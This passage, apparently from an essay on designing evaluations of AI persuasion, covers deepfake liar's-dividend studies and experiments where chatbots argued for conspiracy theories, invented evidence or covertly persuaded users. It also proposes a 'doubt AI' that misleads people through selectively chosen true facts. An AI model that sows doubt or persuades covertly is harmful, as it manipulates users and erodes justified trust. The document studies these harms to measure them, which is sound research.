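Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a benefit with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited through German-language social media and a survey site, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, with the statement written in the uncertainty style that Schiff and colleagues had used.

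Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. The two politicians averaged 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology, and 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim. The overall difference of 1.22 points is nearly one standard deviation, several times larger than any effect on support that Schiff and colleagues found.

Both results could easily be right, because a deepfake claim may work better than an apology but no better than silence. Schiff and colleagues compared deepfake claims about videos with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. The apology may have hurt the politician, since slurred speech can come from tiredness or illness, and apologising more or less confirms that drink was the cause. Grohmann and colleagues didn't test silence, so their experiment can't show whether the deepfake claim helped, the apology hurt, or both.

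Other differences between the studies may matter too. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made those videos harder to discredit. The participants in Grohmann and colleagues' study didn't know the politicians and couldn't vote for them, and most were students. The researchers also measured leadership ability, which people can acknowledge in a politician they would never support.

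The German participants rated one politician about a point higher as a leader after the deepfake claim than after the apology, even though they were undecided on average about whether the video was fake. On a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated", 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "technically manipulated", their average rating of the video was 3.32 after the apology and 4.12 after the deepfake claim.

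Neither team found that a false claim clearly damaged trust in the media, except when Schiff and colleagues compared it with an apology in the text experiment. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that journalists had got the story right. In the German experiment, people who thought the video was fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but they may have distrusted the media beforehand. Each team tested only a single false claim, so neither can rule out damage from hearing such claims every week.

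Outside the laboratory, calling a recording AI-generated can fail to make people doubt it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines public responses to a Sudanese figure who made this claim about a recording. Most people who responded rejected the claim, arguing that AI could not have produced the insider jokes and local jargon, but that argument will get weaker as AI improves.

### Doubt or loyalty

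Politicians might keep support because people doubt the story, or because supporters stay loyal whether they believe it or not. If the second explanation is right, the liar's dividend would be a poor model for the vaccine example, since few people feel loyalty to being unvaccinated.

The best evidence for doubt comes from the last American experiment, in which the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician gave no response, 44% of participants thought so, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. More than half of each drop went to the middle answer, which rose from 31% to 36% and 38% respectively, and the rest went to disbelief.

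Three earlier experiments found no clear change in belief, although support rose in most of their text comparisons. But their questions were vaguer. Someone who agrees that "I believe the story about the politician" could mean the news report or the politician's reply. The researchers had also expected the uncertainty message to make people's answers more varied, but in the first experiment the answers were, if anything, less varied than with silence, perhaps because people with strong views moved towards the middle. An evaluator therefore shouldn't expect people to disagree more with each other when each becomes less certain.

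Loyalty can't explain all of the increase in support. The rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party, but also by 0.17 among members of the opposing party, who had no such loyalty. The German participants had no party ties to the politicians either.

But doubt can't explain everything, because reputations and beliefs sometimes change separately. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which Americans who saw a fake video of a politician twice thought less of her than those who saw it once, but didn't find its claims any more believable. The reverse happened in the Netherlands, where Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people a real speech about EU climate policy. Some then read a bogus fact-check that called the speech a deepfake or said it contained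 errors. Both versions made the speech less credible, even three days later, but didn't change support for the policy. People found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, yet it reduced the speech's credibility just as much.

A politician who calls a story fake might also benefit without making anyone doubt it, because he looks strong or seems to share voters' suspicion of journalists.

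### What a mediation analysis can establish

Researchers often try to settle such questions with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through some measured step and the part that doesn't. Grohmann and colleagues did this for the belief that the video was fake:

1. The deepfake claim raised people's ratings of how manipulated the video seemed by 0.94 points.
2. Among people who had read the same response, each extra point on that rating went with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher.
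3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.20 points, out of the total of 1.22.

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that doubt about the video explains about a sixth of the benefit. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 0.37, would be less than a third of it.

The second step is weak because the researchers randomly assigned the politician's response, but not how suspicious each person became. Suppose that suspicion has no influence on leadership ratings. The deepfake claim makes everyone one point more suspicious of the video and, because fighting back looks strong, also raises everyone's leadership rating by one point. Half of the viewers are generous to politicians. They rate any politician two points higher as a leader and are two points more suspicious of any video used to accuse one. Among people who read the same response, each extra point of suspicion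 then goes with one extra point on the leadership rating. When the researchers multiply the one-point rise in suspicion by this one-to-one relationship, they wrongly attribute the entire effect to suspicion.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that this kind of error is very common because the step researchers measure usually correlates with others they don't. Cause and effect can also be reversed. Someone who has just rated a politician as a capable leader may decide that the embarrassing video must be fake. The opposite error is also possible, since a single imprecise question about suspicion would tend to understate suspicion's role.

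Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) point out in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that running an experiment doesn't remove all of these problems. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* sets out a method for calculating how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. Schiff and colleagues decided that the necessary assumptions weren't credible in their case and reported belief only as an outcome. A mediation analysis can still cast doubt on an explanation. If a deepfake claim raised support without making anyone more suspicious of the video, suspicion would be an unlikely cause.

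Schiff and colleagues instead varied the message, giving some people the uncertainty claim and others the rallying claim. They assigned the messages at random, so they know the uncertainty claim was enough by itself to raise support, but not whether it did so by making people uncertain. The two claims lowered belief by almost the same amount, so comparing them didn't separate doubt from loyalty as cleanly as the researchers had hoped.

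A better test would take the politician out of the message. Some participants could read an unrelated source's warning that many recent stories have turned out to be fake, while the politician stays silent. If support for him still rose, neither loyalty nor his show of strength could easily explain it. An equivalent AI evaluation would have a chatbot raise doubts about the evidence for a vaccine without criticising doctors or praising an alternative.

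Researchers can also try to reverse the doubt. In one American experiment, the uncertainty claim raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when a fact-check then confirmed the original story. This fits the idea that doubt was protecting the politician. But both estimates are imprecise, and the fact-check also told people that he had lied about the story, which gave even those who had believed it all along a reason to stop supporting him.

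### Outcomes for the vaccine example

No evaluator should let people miss real vaccinations for the sake of an experiment. For a similar reason, Schiff and colleagues used politicians who had left office, to avoid influencing real votes. To study doubt about vaccines, an evaluator could use a game in which each participant looks after a character for ten simulated weeks and loses part of a bonus if the character falls ill. The game includes an invented vaccine that is safe and works well.

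Participants first read about the vaccine's trials. They then talk with an AI that either raises doubts about the evidence or discusses something unrelated. Each week they can vaccinate the character, refuse the vaccine for good, or do nothing. They can also buy an independent summary of the trials for 10p. The table shows invented results for 500 people in each group.

| What people did in ten weeks | Unrelated conversation | AI that raised doubts |
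|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated in the first week | 250 | 150 |
| Vaccinated later | 100 | 125 |
| Refused for good | 50 | 55 |
| Never decided, but bought the summary | 40 | 30 |
| Never decided and bought nothing | 60 | 140 |

If the evaluator counted only refusals, the actions that match the AI's position, she would see a rise from 10% to 11% and conclude that the AI had no effect. But the share who never decided rose from 20% to 34%. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that 14-point rise is about 9 to 19 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

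The other rows help distinguish delay from giving up. In the first week, the vaccination rate was 20 points lower in the group that heard the doubts (30% against 50%). By the tenth week the gap was 15 points (55% against 70%), so about a quarter of the initial loss was delay. Most of the additional undecided people also bought nothing, which suggests that they had given up on finding out. The evaluator could check this against their credences, because someone who is 55% sure that the vaccine works and won't spend 10p on the trial summary may have given up, while someone who is 95% sure may just not have got round to being vaccinated.

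She should calculate these shares out of everyone she assigned to a group, including people who close the game early. If she looked only at how long vaccinated people waited, she would leave out everyone who never decided.

She could also book the vaccine automatically for a random half of each group, who would then have to cancel if they didn't want it. If the doubts lowered vaccination only among people who had to book for themselves, the AI had mainly made people hesitate. If many people also cancelled their automatic bookings, it had turned them against the vaccine.

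Another version of the game could use a vaccine that barely works and has serious side effects. People would then be right to avoid it, and an AI that led them to do so would have helped them. If the AI reduced vaccination equally in both versions, it would have made people more hesitant without helping them tell a good vaccine from a bad one.

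## Running the experiment

A single experiment can show whether an AI makes people doubt and whether that doubt harms them. It needs people who start out fairly confident, a mix of claims that do and don't deserve their confidence, and four different conversations.

### The four conversations

Participants begin by rating how likely each of 40 claims is to be true, from 0% to 100%. Twenty are well supported, such as "The continents are slowly moving", and twenty are poorly supported, such as "Crime rises when the moon is full". Only people who rate at least one claim of each kind between 70% and 95% can continue. The software chooses at random which kind of claim each person will discuss, then picks one that the person rated in that range. As a result, people who discuss poorly supported claims are no more gullible on average than people who discuss well-supported ones.

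Each person then answers the questions about certainty, source trust and behaviour. The software randomly assigns her to one of four AIs:

- The doubt AI tries to leave her less sure of the claim, without offering a rival claim.
- The opposing AI tries to convince her that the claim is false.
- The informing AI gives her a balanced account of the evidence.
- The unrelated AI talks about something else.

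Afterwards she answers the same questions again.

The first three AIs work from the same notes on the evidence, write messages of the same length, and may only make accurate statements. Their instructions differ only in the goal. Without these limits, the doubt AI might do well just because it made more claims or invented some.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Doubt AI and unrelated AI | The whole effect of an AI that sows doubt |
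| Opposing AI and unrelated AI | The effect that a standard persuasion evaluation measures |
| Doubt AI and opposing AI | Whether people end up in a different state when the AI aims for doubt instead of conversion |
| Informing AI and unrelated AI | How far the evidence moves people when an AI presents it fairly |
| Doubt AI and informing AI | How much the choice of facts and the wording add |

The last comparison could show no difference if participants steer the conversation. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people used chatbots to research political facts, and their resulting beliefs did not differ when the researchers told the chatbots to use persuasive techniques. The AI should therefore start the conversation by discussing the chosen claim.

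### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the best existing template for this design. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Since the same kind of person heard either side, any difference between the two effects came from the arguments, not the audience.

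The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In both, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third used the ordinary version with an instruction to argue only with accurate information.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
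| Ordinary | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Ordinary, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When the AI was allowed to lie, it misled people about as well as it corrected them on average, but correcting them produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory. When it argued for the theory, 7% moved that far, and most of the changes were small.

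The accuracy instruction worked partly because the AI didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the AI did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the effect it had without the instruction, even though only about 6% of its supporting claims were false. It could pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The four-group design includes the informing AI to expose this kind of selection.

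The fourth experiment tested four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14 points when told to raise it, because it mostly refused or argued against the belief.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also had people write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 9 points, and no model's increase was statistically significant. People apparently came to believe things they were not prepared to say in public. The posts were hypothetical, though, so this measured only intentions.

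### What a doubt condition would add

These participants rated their belief at about 55 before the AI wrote anything. They were already in doubt, so the AI could only move them toward belief or disbelief. To test whether an AI can create doubt, an evaluator has to start with people who are at least somewhat confident. Costello and colleagues list "sowing doubt in skeptics" as a next step.

About 91% of the theories were also false, and only 2% were true, so arguing against them nearly always helped the participant. An AI that argued just as well against true claims would have got the same results, so the new design includes both true and false claims.

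The researchers left out a control group because people in earlier studies hardly changed their beliefs after an unrelated chat. That is reasonable for people who start near the middle, but it would be a mistake for people selected for high ratings, which tend to fall on a second measurement because of regression to the mean.

The result on sharing suggests another use for a doubt condition. People became less willing to promote their theory even when the argument against it hadn't changed their belief, perhaps because the argument made them more cautious about posting something that might be false. If the claim were true, the same caution would be a loss, because someone who still thinks a vaccine is safe might stop recommending it to friends. Participants should therefore say before and after the conversation how willing they are to share the claim.

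The evaluator also has to check that the doubt AI followed its instructions. A separate model can read each transcript and judge whether the AI tried to raise doubt, and whether it argued that the claim is false. In the conspiracy experiments, such a judge agreed with human coders 84% of the time. The evaluator should keep every participant in the main analysis, including those whose AI refused, and report the refusals separately. If she dropped those participants, the people left in the doubt group might no longer resemble the control group.

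### How many people it takes

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with the usual 5% test. The number she needs in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 5² ≈ 251.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because she divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large, 2.5 points, takes four times as many people, about 1,004 per group. A realistic figure lies between the two, since detecting the 4-point loss of confidence that Sevi and Mekik found would take 392 per group.

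The evaluator can use fewer people by adjusting for their first ratings. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, the first accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the second. Adjusting removes that part, so the evaluator needs only 51% as many people, which is 128 per group to detect a 5-point difference or 512 to detect a 2.5-point one.

She may not get the full reduction in sample size here, because everyone in the study starts between 70% and 95%, and a narrow range of first ratings usually predicts later ones less well. At a correlation of 0.4, she would need only 16% fewer participants. Asking more than once beforehand helps. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* used six earlier ratings from each participant, along with some other information, and estimated its main effect with a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations. Comparing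 raw averages in groups of that size would typically give a standard error of about 0.04, so the earlier ratings probably improved precision as much as recruiting several times as many participants would have.

Comparing effects between claim types takes more people than measuring one effect. To learn whether the doubt AI lowers ratings of well-supported claims more than ratings of poorly supported ones, the evaluator subtracts one effect from the other. Each effect is already a difference between two groups, so the result contains the random error of four groups. Without adjusting for first ratings, she needs 502 people in total to detect one 5-point effect, about 2,000 to detect a 5-point difference between two effects, and about 8,000 to detect a 2.5-point difference.

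She also needs enough claims of each kind, because the AI's effect can vary from claim to claim. In the conspiracy experiments, the gap between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 39 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, but 18 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base. With only one claim of each kind, she couldn't tell whether a difference came from the quality of the evidence or from something peculiar to one of the claims. Suppose the AI's true effect varies between claims with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one claim of each kind, the comparison has a standard error of at least 7 points, however many people take part. With 20 of each, that minimum falls to 1.6 points.

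A sensible sample is 500 people for each of the eight combinations of AI and claim type, or 4,000 in all. At a correlation of 0.7, this can detect an effect of about 2.5 points within one type of claim, and a difference of about 3.6 points between the types before allowing for variation among claims. At a correlation of 0.4, those figures rise to about 3.2 and 4.6 points. The evaluator should also announce one main comparison in advance, such as credence in well-supported claims after the doubt AI versus after the unrelated AI, because with eight combinations and half a dozen measures, a few striking results will appear by chance.

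### How long doubt lasts

Conversations in experiments are short and concentrated. In ordinary use, an AI might weaken someone's confidence gradually, over months. The longest test so far suggests that this is much harder than persuading people in a single sitting.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot that the researchers had built. For some voters, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. At the end of the study, another group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion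 moved views by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved them by 21.

The chatbot did not deliver most of the intended covert persuasion. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was supposed to influence, and 40% of those people never saw it mentioned. When it did mention basic income, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of opportunity can't fully explain the results, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as much persuasion, yet their views shifted no more than other people's.

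An AI that sowed doubt about one vaccine would also have few chances to bring it up. An AI that sowed doubt about experts or newspapers in general might have more, since a remark that the experts often get these things wrong fits into almost any conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this. The eight-week study doesn't rule out a slow loss of confidence, since it didn't measure certainty. The researchers also cancelled a second follow-up because the first effect was so small.

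Their pilot test offers weak evidence that some kinds of doubt last. For about a week, the chatbot told some participants that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. Afterward, the first group agreed less than the second that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations. Eight weeks later, the difference was still about 0.1, while the effect on the five attitude questions combined had faded from 0.17 to 0.06. By the ninth week, neither effect was statistically significant. The result also comes from only one of five questions, in a test that the researchers hadn't preregistered. And because the evidence on social media is mixed, the change may have made participants' beliefs more accurate. Still, the question measures belief about scientific consensus, which the tobacco companies also tried to change.

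Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory results haven't carried over to politics. In one 2026 campaign, AI chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they contacted. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in that year's midterm elections and still did worse than the polls predicted. This is decent evidence against mass conversion but weaker evidence against widespread doubt, because an AI that left voters of both parties too unsure to vote wouldn't produce a swing towards either party.

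Follow-ups after two weeks and three months would be a reasonable start for the four-group experiment. The eight-week study, which paid $10 for the last survey, kept 81% of its participants to the end. The evaluator should check whether the doubt group drops out more often than the others. People who have lost trust in researchers may not answer a researcher's email, and their absence would make the doubt seem to have faded.

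### Consent and debriefing

Researchers should tell participants, before they consent, that an AI may try to change their minds and may mislead them. The warning shouldn't spoil the results, because a similar one in Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts* made no detectable difference to the AI's effect.

Correcting people afterwards is harder. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who had heard the case for a theory first read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant who began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour was 99% sure after the AI's arguments and 10% sure after the correction.

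That method suits false claims, but the AI that raises doubt makes only accurate ones. The second AI therefore has nothing to rebut and must instead supply what the first left out. If the first AI also persuaded a participant that geologists can't be trusted, a correction that cites geologists may not help. The debriefing might even add to the damage. Telling participants that a plausible, well-informed chatbot was trying to mislead them also gives them a general warning about misleading information, and some warnings of that kind have lowered belief in true headlines.

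Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, so their results can't show whether trust also recovered or whether doubt returned a week later. The evaluator should therefore ask about source trust again after the debriefing and at both follow-ups, and use true and false headlines to see whether d′ or c has changed. She should also check the results once about 200 people in each group have answered the two-week follow-up, which is enough to estimate any remaining loss of trust to within about 3 points. If she finds a loss, she should stop recruiting and improve the debriefing.

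Debriefing people on the first day prevents the evaluator from measuring how long their doubt would have lasted. With an ethics committee's approval, the evaluator could delay the debriefing by two weeks for a random half of the people who discussed the poorly supported claims. The delay would do them no harm, because they would only be less sure of a poorly supported claim, such as that the full moon causes crime.

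A drawback of harmless subjects is that people may give up beliefs about them more easily than beliefs about medicine, because few people care how fast continents move or have strong feelings about geologists. An invented vaccine, like the one in the simulated ten-week game, is closer to a real medical topic and doesn't put anyone's health at risk.

### What simulated participants can replace

Recruiting four thousand people is expensive, so researchers increasingly rehearse experiments on language models told to answer as particular people would. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* used GPT-4 to simulate responses to 70 American survey experiments, which covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology writes that such models can predict many results "surprisingly well".

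Language models are poor substitutes for human participants in experiments on doubt. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people in the UK rate their opinions before and after reading comments from Reddit. They then had six models play each person, using that person's real starting opinion and a description of them. The models gave too many neutral answers. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. In an experiment on doubt, that pattern would make the AI being tested appear to cause doubt, even if real people would have ignored it.

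Models are also bad at identifying which arguments persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and then say which replies changed their minds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18 at picking out those replies. Moore and colleagues likewise found that ordinary simulated people don't reproduce how human beliefs change during a conversation.

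Simulation would save the most money on the comparison between claim types, but that is also where it is least reliable. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews research in which models can recover the direction of some effects but distort their sizes, and have more trouble with differences between effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used models in place of people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, and only some of the conclusions held up.

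*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to pilot and revise a study before real people take part. The pilot can reveal a confusing question, or a doubt AI that keeps shifting from raising doubts to open opposition. Real use can still bring surprises. Before the eight-week study, the researchers tested their chatbot on real messages from participants, and it brought up basic income in 23% to 30% of the test conversations. They expected nearly everyone to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third of participants had.

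*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies another option, which is to collect human answers and add the models' predictions as extra measurements. Good predictions make the estimates more precise, and the evaluator still has her human data if the predictions are bad.

### Reading the results

The results in this table are invented. Each row describes 500 people whose credence averaged 85% before the conversation. People estimated how many of 100 statements by experts on the subject would be accurate. The last two columns show their estimates right after the conversation and two weeks after the debriefing.

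| Claim and AI | Credence afterwards | Certainty (0–10) | Lost 20 points or more, still above 50 | Fell below 50 | Trust in experts | Trust two weeks after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well supported** | | | | | | |
| Unrelated | 83% | 7.4 | 6% | 2% | 80 | 80 |
| Informing | 87% | 7.8 | 4% | 1% | 82 | 81 |
| Opposing | 67% | 6.9 | 22% | 22% | 73 | 78 |
| Doubt | 68% | 5.2 | 46% | 7% | 66 | 74 |
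| **Poorly supported** | | | | | | |
| Unrelated | 83% | 7.4 | 6% | 2% | 80 | 80 |
| Informing | 55% | 6.8 | 30% | 38% | 81 | 81 |
| Opposing | 50% | 7.0 | 26% | 46% | 81 | 80 |
| Doubt | 67% | 5.3 | 47% | 8% | 67 | 75 |

Credence fell from 85% to 83% after the unrelated conversations, which contained no arguments. The evaluator should therefore measure every other effect relative to 83%.

On well-supported claims, the opposing AI lowered credence by 16 points and the doubt AI by 15, which is no real difference, but they affected their audiences differently. Compared with the control group, the opposing AI pushed an extra 20% of people below 50, while the doubt AI pushed an extra 5%. The doubt AI left nearly half of its audience on the same side but at least 20 points less sure. It also lowered certainty by 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 for the opposing AI. Counting only the people pushed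 below 50 would make the doubt AI look a quarter as powerful as the opposing AI.

The doubt AI lowered credence in poorly supported claims by 16 points and in well-supported ones by 15, so people who talked with it believed less overall without getting much better at telling the two apart. An evaluator who had tested only poorly supported claims might have praised it for correcting people. The informing AI lowered credence in poorly supported claims by 28 points and raised it in well-supported ones by 4, so people who talked with it did get better at telling them apart.

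People who discussed a well-supported claim with the doubt AI were 19 points less confident in it afterward than people who discussed it with the informing AI. Both AIs worked from the same notes and made only accurate statements, so the difference probably came from what the doubt AI mentioned and how it phrased it.

Suppose fact-checkers find that 85 of 100 statements by these experts are accurate. People in the control group expected 80. People who discussed a well-supported claim with the doubt AI expected 66, and two weeks after the debriefing they still expected only 74. If their credence in the claim had returned to 83% by then, a follow-up that measured only that credence would have missed the problem. The evaluator still owes these people a better correction, and she shouldn't put anyone else through the doubt conversation until she has one that works.
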